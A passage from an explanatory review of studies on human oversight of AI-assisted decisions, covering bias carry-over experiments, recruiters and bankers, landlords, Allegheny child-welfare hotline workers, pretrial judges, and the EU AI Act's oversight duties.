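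The evidence for the reversal is weak. To rule out differences in qualifications, the researchers counted only pairs in which both candidates had the same total score. Just 130 participants saw such pairs both before and after using the AI, leaving 31 to 37 in each of the four groups. More than half of the participants had no such pair in at least one phase, so many of the 130 probably had only one or two in each. A single choice could then greatly change a person's measured bias.

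Several differences could explain why the rental study found no lasting effect. Its participants saw only ten predictions, compared with 20 in the gender experiment and 40 or 60 in the tissue experiments. The bias was also harder to learn, because a bidder would have had to work out roughly how much the model lowered the price for a Black host, while someone classifying tissue needed to remember only one wrong label. The rental study's explanations showed the effect of race among those of other features, whereas the counterfactuals in the gender experiment hid the real reason. The rental study could also have missed a small effect.

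In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning at the start could prevent the carry-over in the tissue task. In the first of three experiments, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some neither. With the AI, their error rates on the critical images were 13%, 20% and 29% respectively. After the AI was removed, the rates were 7%, 13% and 19%, and these differences were not significant.

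A general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes worked better in the second experiment. After the AI was gone, people who had read the warning made errors about 14% of the time, compared with 28% for people who had not. In the third experiment, the rates were 15% with the warning, 24% without it and 6% for people who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the carry-over, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this experiment supports their conclusion less strongly than it first appears. The warning also did little while the AI was giving advice. Error rates were then 32% with the warning and 35% without it, compared with 4% for people working alone.

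## Professionals, public agencies and the law on human oversight

Most participants in these experiments were online workers or students, and nobody lost a job, a loan or a home because of their choices. Professionals might do better, since they know the work and may be held responsible for the result.

### Recruiters and bankers

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The researchers work for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service.

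They first had 528 members of the public do two tasks. In one, each person added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, each person received a loan, saw it triple in value and decided how much to pay back. The professionals then chose between pairs of these people, 12 pairs each. Recruiters chose whom to hire for the adding task, and bankers chose whom to lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they picked had performed.

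A third of the professionals worked unaided. The rest saw recommendations from either a "generic" or a "fair" AI, with feature-based explanations shown as plus and minus signs. The generic AI used gender and nationality as inputs, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair AI did not receive those inputs, but others could still act as proxies for them, as income could for gender. The researchers had tried stronger corrections but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at once.

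The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Their choices favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also biased their choices against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

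Professionals rejected many of the AI's recommendations, so blind obedience does not explain this. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. But oversight prevents discrimination only if people reject the discriminatory recommendations in particular. The professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality also influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one.

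In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers from the experiment said they saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines, so they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are. But the experiment gave people a similar motive by paying them for picking applicants who performed well, much as the rental task rewarded accurate guesses about prices.

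### Landlords

The closest counterpart to the rental task is a study of landlords, who are on the other side of the market. American landlords often buy screening reports that list a prospective tenant's criminal and eviction records, and some also include a risk score. Wonyoung So (2022) recruited 209 people on Mechanical Turk for *Which Information Matters?* who said they were landlords, most of them with ten units or fewer. Each participant judged 25 fictitious applicants and could accept them, reject them, or accept them in return for a security deposit.

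The reports differed in how much they revealed about a record. The table gives approximate acceptance rates, calculated from the odds ratios in the paper.

| What the report showed | No record | Minor or unresolved record | Serious record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a record existed | 92% | 74% | 73% |
| Details of the record | 95% | 72% | 60% |
| A risk score, with details behind a link | 95% | 62% | 39% |

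Minor or unresolved records included arrests without a conviction and eviction cases that a judge had dismissed. Seeing those details did not make landlords more lenient, and 54 of them wrote that they applied a blanket policy to eviction records. Acceptance was lowest when the report showed a "mid" or "high" risk score. In So's view, this is evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. That is plausible, but the paper compares each format with the least detailed one and does not test scores directly against details. Landlords who saw a score also had to click to read the details, and some may not have clicked.

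The experiment did not test racial discrimination directly, because the reports carried no names. According to So, the records act as a proxy for race. Black and Hispanic Americans are more likely to have criminal and eviction records, so a harsher response to those records falls more heavily on them even if the landlord never learns an applicant's race.

### Child welfare workers

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has helped them by using public records about the family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. For the riskiest cases the default is to investigate, and workers need a supervisor's approval to do otherwise. The county later discovered that a technical fault had distorted some scores, mainly by returning zeros where the family did have a history. As a result, workers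 had received wrong advice about real children, which researchers could not ethically have arranged.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared 12,680 reports from before the launch with 10,946 from after it. Workers investigated 77% of the cases that qualified for the high-risk default, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%, which shows that they used the scores. But they did not always follow them. When the fault made a score too low, workers investigated more often than in correctly scored cases with the same underlying score. Those investigations were also more likely to end with the county offering the family services or reopening an old case, which suggests the workers had noticed real risks that the displayed score did not reflect.

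The racial gap in investigations was smaller than the tool would have produced alone.

| Who decides | Black children | Other children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The displayed scores alone (hypothetical) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

If workers had followed the scores in some cases and decided the rest as before, the gap should have been between 9 and 15 points. It stayed at 9, which suggests they did more than dilute the tool's disparity. Unlike the researchers in the rental study, Fogliato and colleagues also found no sign of a disparate interaction by race. They attribute the smaller gap to other information workers used, such as what the caller had said.

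In an earlier paper with the same main title, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) reported that workers were less likely to follow wrong scores, even when overriding them required a supervisor's approval. The evidence is less reassuring about scores that were too high. The later analysis found hints that workers investigated too often when the tool wrongly marked a case as high-risk, but there were only 41 such cases.

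Online experiments rarely reproduce these workers' conditions. The workers could hear the caller's account and look up the original records, and many had learned to do the job before the tool existed. Their decisions also had consequences for children. Any of these conditions could have helped them catch errors, but the county did not vary them separately, so the study cannot show which did. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of the hotline, found no evidence that more experienced workers were better at compensating for the errors. The fault also did not affect cases at random, so the affected families may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not observe.

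A newer study is more favourable to the tool. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) analysed almost 80,000 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, workers were 11 points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. That gap narrowed by 3.3 points after the launch, mostly because of changes in high-risk cases. The gap in how often courts removed children from their homes within three months also narrowed, by about 1.7 points, or roughly half.

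Fogliato and colleagues had found no change after the launch. The newer study covers more years and later versions of the tool, and it compares only Black and White children. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement. The newer study's result for investigations depends on the assumption that nothing else after August 2016 affected Black and White families differently. Its result for removals is stronger, because the researchers could also compare these cases with abuse allegations that the county must by law investigate regardless of the score. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan have a stake in the tool, since they co-wrote the 2017 report on its development.

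If the newer result is right, it covers a case that the rental experiment could not test well, because its bidders had little bias for advice to correct. Allegheny's workers started with a large racial gap, and a tool with a firm default for high-risk cases appears to have reduced it. Rittenhouse and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills in which access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in contact with child protection services, though only 4% of the children involved with the system there were Black.

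### Judges

Studies of courts are less encouraging. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* describes the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score that American courts use. In preliminary data, giving the score to a judge had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Randomisation makes this better evidence of its effect than a comparison of decisions before and after a court adopts the score. But larger effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out, and one judge may not be typical.

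When judges do use risk scores, they may use them unevenly. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Albright in which the racial gap in incarceration widened after courts adopted the scores. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones, which is an example of disparate interaction in real cases. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more closely.

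### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's high-risk list includes AI for hiring and for judging creditworthiness, the two kinds of decision in the European experiment.

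These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses on that list and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how the Act divides responsibility for overseers' awareness of automation bias and why the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. The provider must make awareness possible, but the overseer usually works for someone else. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on automation bias. Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or the skills an overseer needs.

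Knowing that an AI could be biased may also help little. The recruiters and bankers knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and in the tissue experiments a general warning had little effect while the AI was still giving advice. Relying too little on an AI can be a problem too. The professionals relied on the AI too little to benefit from its accuracy, yet still adopted its bias against women.

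### Whether the law should rely on reviewers

Ben Green, Chen's co-author on the pretrial experiments, makes the best-known case against relying on oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies lend undeserved legitimacy to faulty algorithms and let agencies shift blame to the employees who use them. Green proposes that agencies be required to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports their plan for human oversight. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

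Oversight is difficult partly because a reviewer sees one case at a time, while discrimination may be visible only across many. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI that evaluates job interviews. Its overseers have to check both the results for individual applicants and how the system works for whole groups, but with many applicants and little time, they may miss its faults. People may not naturally look for patterns across cases, either. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants who had to oversee an AI that graded tests began by trying to grade all the tests themselves.

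The strongest evidence for keeping a reviewer is that Allegheny's workers did correct some errors. Another argument is that when a decision harms someone, a person should have to answer for it. This argument holds only if that person had real control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets the condition that someone must have understood the system and been able to influence it, which rules out a manager who is responsible in name only. Hotline workers with access to the original records come closer to meeting this condition than a recruiter who feels unable to question company guidelines.

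Wang and colleagues advise reducing a model's bias before people use it. Like Green's proposal, this shifts some of the burden from the individual reviewer to the organisation. The European experiment partly supports this advice, because the fair AI removed the gender gap in choices but not the bias by nationality. Work before launch also cannot catch every problem. Allegheny's fault arose when the tool retrieved records in live use, so correcting the model beforehand would not have prevented it.
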